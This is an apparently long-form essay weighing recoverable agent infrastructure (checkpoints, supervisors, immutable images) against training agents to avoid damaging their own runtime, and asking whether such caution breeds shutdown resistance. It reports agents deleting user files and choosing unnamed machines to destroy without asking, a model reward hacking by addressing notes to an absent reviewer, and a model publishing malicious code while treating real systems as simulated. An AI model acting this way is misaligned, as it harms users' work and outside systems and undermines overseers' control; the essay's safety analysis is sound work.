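# Recoverable infrastructure for AI agents as a substitute for training them to protect themselves

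## Agents that can break the machine they run on

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, such as a shell command or a file edit, and a program around the model runs the call on a computer and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next call. That program, its files and its saved memory are often on the same computer, so an agent with a shell can damage what it needs to keep working. It can kill its own process, delete its own tools or overwrite its own notes. Developers can train the model to avoid such damage, or they can set up the infrastructure so that the damage is easy to undo. The choice matters for AI safety because some people in the field fear that an agent trained to protect the system it runs on will also learn to protect itself against the people who operate it.

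An agent can cause this damage during an ordinary programming chore. A test server for a website often runs under Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript, and the operating system lists it as "node". If the server hangs, an agent that has to stop it may kill every process with that name. That can include the agent's own coding tool, since many such tools also run on Node.js. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, reported that killing "node" crashed the whole editor, which stopped the agent too.

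A narrower command can also crash an agent. SynapseAI's *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, crashing inside a container when either the user or the agent killed a background process. It exited with code 137, which on Linux means that an unconditional kill signal ended the program. SynapseAI attributes the crash in general terms to a misconfigured container, but its workaround suggests a more specific cause. The user starts the server with `setsid`, which runs a program in its own session. If that helps, the signal had probably been reaching Claude Code as well as the server. With the workaround, Claude Code can no longer monitor the server or report when it stops.

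Deleting files can have the same effect as killing a process. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a deletion on a developer's Mac that erased years of project files and family photos and also left Claude Code unable to reach its backend. The disk had already zeroed the freed blocks, so nobody could recover the files. Docker sells container software and has an interest in such stories, but the case shows that one command can harm both the user and the system the agent runs on.

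### The agent, the harness and the sandbox

The model only produces text, usually on a provider's servers. The harness sends it the conversation so far, finds the tool calls in the reply, executes them and adds the results to the history. The agent's runtime is everything it needs to keep running, including the harness and its processes, files, tools, memory and credentials. A careful developer also runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine.

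The damage from an accident depends on where the harness runs. If it runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, an agent can kill every process in the sandbox without stopping the loop, and the model receives an error message at its next step. If the harness and server share one container, the same command ends the run. The command doesn't change the model's weights in either case. A coding agent that "kills itself" therefore ends one run and perhaps loses any history the harness had not saved, while the same model keeps answering in other sessions.

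A developer can also block the command before it runs. GitHub did this in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.355* (2025) lists a fix that keeps the agent from running `pkill`, which kills processes by name, on its own process. By May 2026, GitHub had to fix a safety filter that was rejecting valid kill commands, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.52* (2026). The example given is `kill -0`, which only checks whether a process exists. The filter rejected it because of the redirection symbols that followed it.

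Guards of this kind are attractive because they don't change the model's dispositions, but they cover only the routes that someone anticipated. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting to Claude Code that makes its file-writing tools refuse any path outside the working directories. The setting covers three named tools, so an agent could still reach the same files through a shell command.

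Reinforcement learning instead changes the model. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each complete attempt, called a trajectory. Training then updates the weights to make the choices in high-scoring trajectories more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. An agent that kills its own harness halfway through a task will often score badly because the task stays unfinished, so training may discourage this even if nobody set out to teach caution.

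### Embedded agency and the anvil problem

Theorists described the underlying problem well before language models had shell access. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Alexei presses buttons and watches a screen from outside the game, and nothing in it can hurt him. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" because the theory treats them as made of different stuff from their surroundings and lets the two interact only through fixed channels. A coding agent whose harness runs as a process on the machine it acts on is in Emmy's position.

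The standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simple explanations count for most. Call the resulting mixture of predictions ν. The value of a history h is then, in simplified form,

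V(h) = max over actions a of Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ r(e) + V(h, a, e) ],

where e is the next observation and r(e) the reward that comes with it. The calculation repeats itself step by step up to a time horizon, and at every step the maximum appears again. In other words, the formula takes for granted that AIXI will still be there to choose the best action tomorrow, whatever it does today. No term in it stands for the machine that carries out the calculation.

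The anvil problem is named after a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted in Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*). Bensinger (2014) developed the argument as a dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*. AIXI could point a sensor at its own memory cells and learn to predict the readings very well. One speaker argues that this would not help, because AIXI cannot consider the hypothesis that its future behaviour depends on those cells.

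In *The Problem with AIXI*, the other speaker, Xia, proposes what amounts to an early version of trained caution. Xia would "make AIXI fear every plausible danger" by lowering its reward slightly as it starts to lift the anvil and raising it as it backs away from a volcano. The reply is that some dangers come without warning, and punishment after the anvil has landed comes too late. AIXI's defenders answer that a learner that has lost reward near fire, lava and acid may settle on the general rule "do not damage the body", because that rule is shorter than a list of hazards that omits anvils. They add that no learner, human beings included, knows what an anvil does without some evidence about anvils.

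The objection about lateness mostly doesn't apply to a language model in training. The system that updates the weights is separate from the runtime, so even if a thousand runs end in a crash, each crash can still change what the model does next time. This makes caution much easier to train than the dialogue allows, but it also makes it possible to train more caution than anyone intended.

Later theory has tried to model the agent as part of its environment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent based on AIXI whose code the environment can read and overwrite. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove common criticisms of AIXI formally, working mainly with a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The anvil problem is therefore a claim about a particular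 formalism, and exactly how far it applies still has to be proved.

### Failing to foresee the damage, and failing to care about it

An agent may crash its own machine because it fails to predict that a command will break its runtime, or because it predicts this correctly but gives the prediction no weight in its choice. AIXI, as Yudkowsky describes it, has the first fault because of how it is defined.

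If the agent's model ν gives all possible next observations a total probability below 1, we can interpret the missing probability as the chance that no further observation comes, meaning that the agent dies. An agent with such a model can anticipate its own death, but whether it avoids death depends on the rewards. Death adds zero to the agent's total reward, so the agent prefers to survive if it expects positive rewards from continuing and prefers to die if it expects only penalties.

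A language model does not share AIXI's blind spot. Its training data includes a great deal about processes, servers and people who killed the wrong one, and nothing in its design stops it from predicting that `pkill node` will end its own run. But it often lacks the information that the harness on its machine is one of the processes called node. The developer can easily fix this by putting the harness's process number into the instructions or adding a guard, neither of which requires the model to value its own survival.

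Indifference is harder to diagnose because the log shows a kill command and then nothing, whether the agent failed to foresee the damage or foresaw it and didn't care. A developer could tell the two apart by asking the agent beforehand what the command will do, or by supplying the missing process number and watching whether the agent changes course. An agent that names the consequence and goes ahead anyway has predicted correctly, and it may have weighed the damage correctly too. If a fresh session starts within seconds and picks up the conversation where it broke off, a run that ends early is only a small nuisance. Whether an agent gives the damage too little weight therefore depends partly on how good the recovery is.

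### Care, self-protection and resistance to shutdown

Discussions of agents that look after their runtime tend to run three behaviours together.

An agent that is careful with files and processes doesn't destroy things without good reason, whoever they belong to. In *Agent YOLO mode gone wild*, a thread on the forum of the coding editor Cursor, a user describes letting the agent run commands without asking, so that it could run tests and fix those that failed. The agent decided that Visual Studio, the user's programming environment, was in its way, and killed it. The user wrote that they had glimpsed what Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, worries about. A reply suggested adding `kill`, `taskkill` and the like to a list of forbidden commands. Killing Visual Studio did the agent no damage, so an agent with a strong interest in its own survival could have done the same.

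An agent avoids damaging itself when it avoids damaging its own runtime. For example, it might stop a stuck server by its process number and leave the harness alone. The motive can be quite ordinary, since the harness also belongs to the user and the user's task can't be finished without it.

An agent that resists being shut down works against an operator who wants it to stop. Shutdown experiments test for this resistance.

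Suppose process 4127 is the harness and the agent declines to kill it. Declining is good work if the user asked only for the server to stop, but it is resistance if the operator asked the agent to end its own session. The command is the same in both cases, so an outside observer has to know who wanted the process to end to tell them apart. Much of the disagreement over trained caution is about whether a model that learns to decline in the first case will also decline in the second.

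### What the proposal claims

The proposal is for developers to rely on recovery where they might otherwise train agents to be cautious. The main tools are checkpoints, which save the state of the sandbox, the conversation or both; restores, which return a run to a checkpoint; and supervisors, which restart an agent after a crash. Simple versions are already in everyday use. GitHub's *Cancel and roll back* explains that Copilot CLI users can return to an earlier prompt and either rewind only the conversation or also revert the files that Copilot changed.

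As an argument about safety, the proposal joins three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Recovery removes the practical need for caution. This fails wherever an agent's action does harm that no restore can undo, or where restoring costs more than care would have.
2. Recovery removes the training pressure towards caution. This fails if crashed trajectories still score worse than the rest, so that the model learns to avoid crashes although each one was cheap to repair.
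3. Removing that pressure prevents a self-protective disposition, a general tendency of the agent to keep itself running or unchanged beyond what the task or the operator asks. This fails if the disposition has some other origin, such as the human writing that the model learned from, or long tasks that reward an agent for still being there at the end.

Some of these claims could be true of a company while others are false. A company might give its customers excellent checkpoints but still train on runs in which every crash counts as a failure. Its customers would then get a cautious agent they had little practical need for. Another company might exclude every crashed run from training and find that its model still resists shutdown, for reasons unrelated to crashes. Evidence that restores work well supports the claim about practical need but has little bearing on the other two.

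Advocates of recovery hold that developers should make it easy to undo the damage an agent does to its own machine, and should avoid teaching the model to fear that damage. Advocates of trained caution hold that the agent itself has to foresee and avoid damage, because recovery will not always work, or work in time. A third view is that taking care of a runtime is ordinary competence with other people's equipment rather than self-preservation.

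## The case for making self-damage cheap to undo

Around 2000, engineers of large internet services faced a similar choice about their servers. They could try to prevent failures, or accept that failures would keep happening and make repairs fast. Much of the case for recoverable agents comes from the engineers who chose fast repairs. Advocates of recoverable agents add a claim about training that had no equivalent for servers.

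### Recovery-oriented computing

In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), David Patterson and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley describe an approach of the same name, which treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". Their failure data from internet sites pointed to operator error as the leading cause of outages.

Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, had already collected similar figures. Administration errors caused 42% of the failures in a mid-1980s study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers. Excluding outages due to overload, human error caused 52% of telephone network outages between 1992 and 1994. Telephone company staff made about half of those errors while doing maintenance.

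An agent with a shell does much of what these operators did: it restarts servers, changes settings and deletes old files. If trained people kept breaking their systems, a developer shouldn't count on a model never to do the same. Models may become much more reliable than people at this work, which would weaken the comparison. But Brown and Patterson also make an argument that doesn't depend on the operator's skill. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that in complex, tightly coupled systems small failures combine in ways that nobody predicts.

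Brown and Patterson's proposal requires a system to detect failures quickly, before they spread. Engineers also have to exercise the repair mechanisms during normal operation, since recovery code that seldom runs often contains bugs. Recovery has to keep working if another failure occurs while it is under way. They describe recovery as a complement to prevention, with careful engineering reducing the number of failures that recovery has to handle. The alignment argument is more radical, because it treats one kind of prevention, a model's trained caution, as a possible danger.

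### How a supervisor restarts an agent

Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed programs that can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. They reasoned that a program has to survive crashes anyway, so a separate procedure for shutting down cleanly only adds code. In an informal comparison, a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to reboot cleanly and 75 seconds to reboot after a crash. When faults occurred, their early prototype completed 78% more client requests than a version that couldn't restart its components separately.

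A crash-only program keeps important data in separate stores, such as databases, so killing the program loses little. Its off switch is outside the program and runs none of its code. An agent fits this design if its harness saves the conversation after every step to a place the agent's commands cannot reach. A new harness process can then read the history and continue from the last completed step.

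Something has to detect the crash and start the new process. In *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003) gives this job to a separate process called a supervisor. Armstrong helped create Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, and he advised programmers to "let it crash". A worker process stops when it meets an error it can't handle, and the supervisor deals with the failure. The supervisor can run on a different machine, so it survives if the worker's machine fails.

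For an agent, a supervisor would work roughly as follows:

1. It detects the failure. The operating system reports when the harness exits. If the harness hangs instead, a request to it times out, or a regular signal called a heartbeat stops arriving.
2. It kills whatever remains of the old process, so that two copies of the agent never work on the same files.
3. It starts a new process from a known-good image, which is a saved copy of the software that somebody has tested, and loads the last saved history.
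4. It counts the restart. After too many restarts within a set period, it stops trying and passes the failure to the supervisor above it.

Supervisors can monitor other supervisors, forming a supervision tree. According to *OTP Design Principles*, the guide to Erlang's standard framework, a supervisor can restart either the failed process alone or all the processes under it. For example, if an agent's harness and browser depend on each other, the supervisor should restart both when either fails.

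The default limit in Erlang is one restart in five seconds. If a second crash occurs within that time, the supervisor terminates its processes and then itself, and the supervisor above either restarts the whole group or terminates too. These limits multiply across levels, so if two levels each allow 10 restarts, a process at the bottom can restart 100 times before the top level terminates. The developer of an agent would probably want far fewer, because every restart can add model charges and cause new damage. A failure that reaches the top of the tree should be passed to a person.

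Armstrong also wants a failing system to attempt a simpler task when it can't do the original one. An agent that keeps breaking its sandbox could lose shell access and carry on with read-only tools, or just report what went wrong.

Crash detection doesn't catch every kind of self-inflicted damage. Candea and Fox exclude data errors from their proposal, along with failures in which a component keeps running but behaves wrongly. An agent that has overwritten its notes with false ones still replies on time, so nothing prompts the supervisor to restart it.

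### Restart loops and the base image

Restarting works well for transient faults, such as a process running out of memory, but the cause of self-inflicted damage often remains after a restart. Suppose an agent whose harness is written in Python deletes the Python interpreter. Each new harness process will fail immediately, and the supervisor will start another. A restart limit ends this loop but doesn't restore Python.

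An immutable base image protects the software an agent needs to run. The operating system, the interpreter and the harness sit in a layer that the agent can't write to, and all the agent's changes go into a second layer on top, called the overlay. In a typical system of this kind, deleting a program from the base only adds a marker to the overlay that hides the program. Returning the overlay to an earlier state removes the marker and brings the program back. If the agent could also change the base, the damage might still be there after every restart.

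The cloud company Fly.io builds its sandboxes, called Sprites, this way. Checkpoints capture the overlay but not the base image, according to documentation that Willison (2026) found inside a Sprite and quotes in *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*. Willison discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work.

The conversation can also cause the failure to repeat. If a supervisor restores the disk and gives the same model the same history and instruction, the model may well choose the same destructive command again. Its choices vary somewhat from run to run, so a plain retry sometimes works, but a developer can't rely on that. The supervisor can instead add a message about what happened, take away the tool that did the damage, or ask a person. The message can make the agent more careful for one run without changing its weights.

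### What fast recovery is worth

Availability is the share of time in which a system works. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gives the standard formula:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Availability depends only on the ratio of mean time to failure (MTTF) to mean time to recovery (MTTR), so halving the recovery time improves availability exactly as much as doubling the time to failure.

Suppose an agent breaks its runtime after every 8 hours of work, on average, and a person takes 30 minutes to rebuild it. Availability is then 480 / (480 + 30), or 94.1%. If a restore takes 9 seconds instead, availability rises to 28,800 / (28,800 + 9), or 99.97%. A developer who kept the 30-minute rebuild and relied on caution alone would have to make failures 200 times rarer to match that, or one in every 1,600 hours (about 67 days) of continuous work.

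Fast recovery also reduces the benefit of training an agent to be cautious. With manual rebuilds, the agent is down for about 515 hours over a year of continuous operation, and training that made failures ten times rarer would prevent about 460 of those hours. With the 9-second restore, annual downtime is less than three hours, so the same training would prevent only about two and a half.

A developer can check recovery time more easily than failure rates. Fox points out that disk makers quoted an average of 120 years between failures, which would take many machine-years to verify, while anyone can time a repair. An agent's developer can deliberately delete the tools in a sandbox and time the restore, but would need thousands of hours of runs to confirm that the agent fails only once in 1,600 hours. Many of these runs can happen in parallel, but the result may not hold for a different kind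 of task.

The example overstates the benefit of fast recovery because it assumes that failures are detected instantly. If every failure goes unnoticed for five minutes, availability is 93.2% with the manual rebuild and 98.9% with the restore. The restore then improves availability about as much as a sevenfold reduction in failures would, which is still useful but far less than the 200-fold equivalent with instant detection. Armando Fox's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* also points out that 99.999% availability allows only about five minutes of downtime a year, which is out of reach if people must take part in every operational decision.

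Availability also measures only time. In April 2002, eBay had an outage of 280 minutes. Fox notes that one six-minute outage a week would have given the same availability, but that each would have affected far fewer users. An agent's availability figure can hide much worse differences. If the agent deletes photographs that have no backup and keeps working, its availability doesn't fall.

### Where the loop lives and where its commands run

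Fly.io sells Sprites to people who run agents, so its June 2026 account of Sprites, *Building Agents that Don't Break Themselves*, is partly advertising. It describes two agents and a demonstration but gives no failure rates.

Both agents keep the harness outside the sandbox. The loop can run safely on an ordinary server, and it works better if its memory and history stay there between sessions.

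SpriteDoc is Fly.io's internal troubleshooting agent. All its sessions run in one Node.js program on a shared server, where a single `pkill node` could end every user's session. SpriteDoc therefore creates a separate sandbox, called a Sprite, the first time a session needs a file or a shell. It copies in the project's source code and discards the Sprite when the session ends. Commands that need the user's access token receive it only while they run, so a saved copy of the Sprite contains no token to steal.

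Hermes Agent is an open-source personal agent that curates its own memory and writes new skills for itself, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* documentation. By default, it runs commands directly on the user's machine. Its readme recommends a sandbox, so that the agent "cannot access its own code, config, or API keys". A Fly.io employee wrote an add-on that sends every command to a Sprite and keeps one Sprite for each task, so that tools from one session are still there in the next. Hermes then stops asking the user to approve dangerous commands, because they no longer run on the machine that the approvals protected. Vercel's *Hermes* describes a similar add-on for sandboxes from a company other than Fly.io, so the design doesn't depend on one vendor.

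The Fly.io employee also ran Hermes itself inside a Sprite and confirmed that the agent's commands ran in a different one. The second sandbox protects the agent as well as the user's computer.

For the demonstration, Fly.io placed two small database files in a Sprite, made a checkpoint and asked the agent to clean up old migrations and "stale binaries". The agent deleted the whole application directory, along with Python and the version-control program Git. Restoring the checkpoint brought back Git and the two database files in about nine seconds.

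This was an easy test, with two files and a checkpoint made just before the damage. It shows that the mechanism works, but not how reliably it would restore a large system with many running processes. Fly.io's launch post for Sprites, *Code And Let Live*, reports another restore that took about one second, so restores don't always take the nine seconds seen in the availability example.

Separating the loop from its commands also leaves some of the runtime exposed. Hermes keeps its memory and skills with the loop and must be able to edit them. If it damages them, restoring the Sprite won't repair them, so the developer needs a separate backup.

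### The alignment argument

*Building Agents that Don't Break Themselves* ends with the line "Telling your agent to be careful is silly." That advice is about instructions and machines. According to the alignment argument, which applies the same idea to training, penalties for self-damage push a model towards protecting itself, and easy recovery makes those penalties unnecessary. Developers should not train a disposition into a model unless they need it, so they should build the recovery layer and drop the penalties.

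Penalties tend to make a model less likely to crash its runtime, but the idea that they also teach it to protect itself is a conjecture. A model could get much the same scores by learning to check a process ID before killing anything, to avoid destructive commands in general, or to keep the current session alive no matter what. These habits may lead to different behavior only when someone legitimately wants the session to end, and a set of programming tasks may never include such a case.

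A developer could find out which habit a model would learn by training two copies on the same tasks, one with the penalties and one without, and then giving both the same shutdown tests. Experience with servers doesn't show this, because a crash doesn't change a server's code.

For deployed agents, developers can test the claim that recovery makes penalties unnecessary by damaging the system and restoring it. The claim holds only for damage that a restore can undo. During training, it also depends on how the developer scores runs. A run that crashes, recovers and finishes the task can get full marks, but if the score also drops for extra time or steps, the crash is still penalized.

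Fox expected an undo function to help human operators learn, because they could make mistakes safely and see what followed. But if the penalty is removed entirely, so that a mistake never lowers an agent's score, training does nothing to discourage the mistake, and the agent may go on breaking its sandbox every few hours. Advocates of recovery can accept this, since they would rather restore the sandbox often than risk a habit of self-protection that is hard to detect.

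That preference is a judgement about risk, and much of the argument's strength comes from it. A needless restore takes seconds and affects one run, but a needless disposition affects every session because they all share the same weights, and the developer may not discover it until an operator tries to stop an agent. If recovery has already made the penalties nearly useless, even a modest chance that the conjecture is right could justify dropping them. But this reasoning assumes that the caution they teach has no other use, and a model's caution about its own runtime may be hard to separate from its caution about the user's files.

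Easy recovery has a safety benefit even if the conjecture is false. Candea and Fox observe that when restarts cause little disruption, a recovery manager can restart a component before confirming that it has failed. Similarly, an operator who can resume an agent within seconds can stop it as soon as something looks wrong, because a false alarm does little harm. An off switch outside the agent also works without the agent's cooperation. The operator must register the stop with the supervisor, which may otherwise detect a dead process and restart the agent. Erlang/OTP provides a separate command for stopping a process deliberately.

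## The case for training caution anyway

Recovery works only where somebody has set it up, and people run many agents on machines with no checkpoint to restore. Advocates of trained caution start their argument from this limitation, because a disposition in the model's weights is present wherever the model runs.

### Machines that nobody prepared

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Within days, users of its coding agent Codex reported that the flagship model, Sol, had deleted their files. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, wrote that it had erased almost everything on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost a production database. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, Lemos had earlier defended the model in a discussion at work and blamed the first loss on the user's settings. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно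 видаляє файли*, reports that a third developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups, and adds that a few complaints aren't enough to establish that the model alone was at fault.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases of such deletion. The users had turned on full access, which lets Codex run commands without a sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can easily happen if, for example, an agent changes the variable in one shell and runs the clean-up command in another, which still has the original path. Codex keeps its settings and session records inside the home folder by default, so the same deletion can damage the agent's runtime along with the user's work.

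OpenAI called this an honest mistake but also said the model shouldn't make it even without a sandbox. OpenAI could have blamed the permissions alone, so it conceded a good deal to those who favor training caution.

OpenAI had measured a related tendency before the release. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it cut off recorded internal coding sessions partway and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the final turn for severity from 0 to 4. Sol reached severity 3, defined as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did.

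Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* gives the rates as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and treats them as rates of destructive behaviour. But severity 3 also covers disabling monitoring systems and uploading private data to unapproved services, so the rate for deletions alone is probably lower. Taken at face value, the figures mean one turn in about 5,300 for Sol and one in about 33,000 for GPT-5.5. Someone who gives the agent 100 instructions a day would see such an action roughly every 53 working days with Sol and every 333 with GPT-5.5. These intervals are only a rough guide, because OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from customer use.

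In one of the internal cases, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines by name. Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, killed active processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains this behaviour, and has seen stronger effects when instructions stress persistence.

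Further training seems to have helped. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that followed Sol in September 2026, was flagged roughly half as often for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had changed both the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning.

Advocates of recovery reply that the users had turned off the protection they needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, by default, Codex on a user's own computer runs commands in a sandbox without network access and can edit files only in the current project. Vaughan argues that these defaults would have blocked the `$HOME` error before any file was lost, and that people should set permissions based on what they can accept losing rather than on what they expect the model to do.

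Default sandboxes would probably prevent most losses of this kind, but not all of them. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex lets the user approve running it outside with full access, and people who use an agent to administer a real machine will often need to. The sandbox also leaves the project itself writable, so an agent can still delete it, and restoring it would require a checkpoint or a copy elsewhere. Vaughan cites a bug report from April 2026 in which an agent decided that its rewrite of a program was complete enough to start cleaning up, and Codex's automatic reviewer approved the command that deleted the whole project.

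### Rewarding an agent for sparing other people's work

Sol had also been trained not to overwrite users' data, so the deletions show that trained caution can fail too. OpenAI began this training with an earlier model, after noticing that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the session. For example, an agent that finds an unfamiliar change in a file may use Git to restore the last committed version, which erases what the user just wrote.

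During reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the agent's own while the agent worked on a coding task. The model received a positive reward if it did not revert the user's edits during the trajectory. In the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI also instructed the agent to ask about conflicting edits before proceeding.

To see whether this worked, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives higher scores to models that preserve the user's changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. A copy of the results published by OwnYourAI also lists 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The score rose by 0.10 over the three releases after GPT-5-Codex, then by 0.12 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

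The new training probably accounts for some of that jump, but the scores don't isolate its effect. OpenAI later said that it had evaluated earlier models with extra prompting meant to prevent overwrites. For GPT-5.6 it dropped this prompting and trained the models to do without it. Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. The earlier models' caution may have come partly from the extra prompting. On a stricter measure, which also requires the agent to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

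Sparing every file would be too simple a rule, because users often ask an agent to undo its own changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to revert their own work after long sessions while protecting the simulated user's work. It reports two more scores from long and difficult sessions, shown here beside the original one.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
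|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first score and worse on the other two. A likely explanation for the 0.01 is that the model lost track of which changes were its own. If it had instead learned to leave all files alone, including the ones it was supposed to revert, the user's work should have survived more often, but it survived less often. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that practice on telling the two kinds of changes apart helps, although that model still failed to revert perfectly in about half the cases.

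### Can a reward for care leave the agent out?

The training of GPT-5.5 matters for the fear of self-protection because it rewards an agent for destroying its own work on request. Caution of this kind is directed at other people's property. A developer can write the difference into the reward:

R = R(task) − α · D(user) − β · D(runtime),

where D(user) is unauthorised damage to the user's things, D(runtime) is damage to the agent's own runtime, and α and β set how heavily each counts. Setting α above zero and β to zero gives an agent a reason to spare the user's files and no direct reason to spare its own process. Whether it still has an indirect reason depends on how the developer scores runs that a crash cuts short.

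In practice the two kinds of damage overlap. The harness usually runs on the user's machine and belongs to the user, so a grader that counts every process killed without permission will also count the harness, which makes β nonzero. The developer can exclude the harness from the damage score or restore it before grading. An advocate of trained caution may object that this teaches the agent a strange exception, that it is free to destroy one of the user's programs.

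As with penalties for crashes, a correct reward doesn't determine which habit the model learns. A model that preserves a simulated user's edits may have learned to destroy nothing without permission, or to keep everything as it is. In the second case, it may resist deleting its own notes when a user tells it to.

Developers can avoid rewarding an agent for keeping everything by including training tasks in which the right action is to destroy something of its own. One such task is reverting its own code, and others could have it delete its working notes or stop its own process when asked. OpenAI's published scores for destructive actions measure what happens to users' work and data, so they can't show whether the same training changed how Codex models treat their own processes or respond to a shutdown request.

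Narrow rewards are also the natural reply for advocates of recovery. Their case doesn't require an agent to be careless with the user's files, so they can accept the penalty on D(user) and object only to the one on D(runtime). The remaining disagreement is much smaller and concerns whether the penalty on D(user) produces a habit that also covers D(runtime).

The advocates of recovery argued that a bad disposition is worse than a bad command because it affects every session. But developers save checkpoints during training and can go back to one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no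 reviewer. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint made before the model learned this and changed the environments responsible. This remedy depends on noticing the problem in time, and a habit of self-protection might not produce such obvious signs in ordinary coding tasks.

### Learning in places that reset

Reinforcement learning normally resets the environment after each attempt, so damage that would matter only after the last scored step doesn't affect the score. The agent can break a machine at the end of a task without lowering its score, unless the grader checks for the damage.

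Robotics researchers faced this problem early because a robot's surroundings don't reset themselves, and somebody has to pick up whatever the robot drops. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach, Shixiang Gu, Julian Ibarz and Sergey Levine proposed training the robot to do the resetting. It learns two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns the robot and its surroundings to where they started.

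The reset policy also serves as a warning. It learns from experience a value Q(s, a), which estimates how well it could still return the robot to the start after the robot takes action a in state s. When the forward policy chooses an action whose value is below a set threshold, the reset policy takes over. A simulated walker near a cliff, for example, turns back before it falls. People step in only if the reset policy fails. In the group's simulated tasks, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets.

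This trains the robot to be cautious about irreversible steps in general. Falling off a cliff and pushing an object out of reach both lower the value, so the robot's own safety gets no special treatment. The weakness is that the value estimates come from experience, which has to include some states from which the robot couldn't return.

Later, in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Archit Sharma and colleagues formally defined learning with few outside interventions and tested existing methods, which performed worse as interventions became rarer. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Annie Xie and colleagues trained agents to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to ask a person for help if they entered one anyway.

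A program can replace a software agent's container in seconds, but an agent that learns its habits in disposable containers may carry them to a machine that nobody will restore. Easy recovery could make this worse if developers rely on it so heavily that the model never faces lasting consequences.

### An agent that kept calling the world a simulation

Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation.

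Throughout the run, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed each of the model's tool results separately to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether the result was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in the remaining 27%.

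So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the long run changed how it interpreted that evidence. Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250, out of almost 1,900, and was close to zero when the model published the code.

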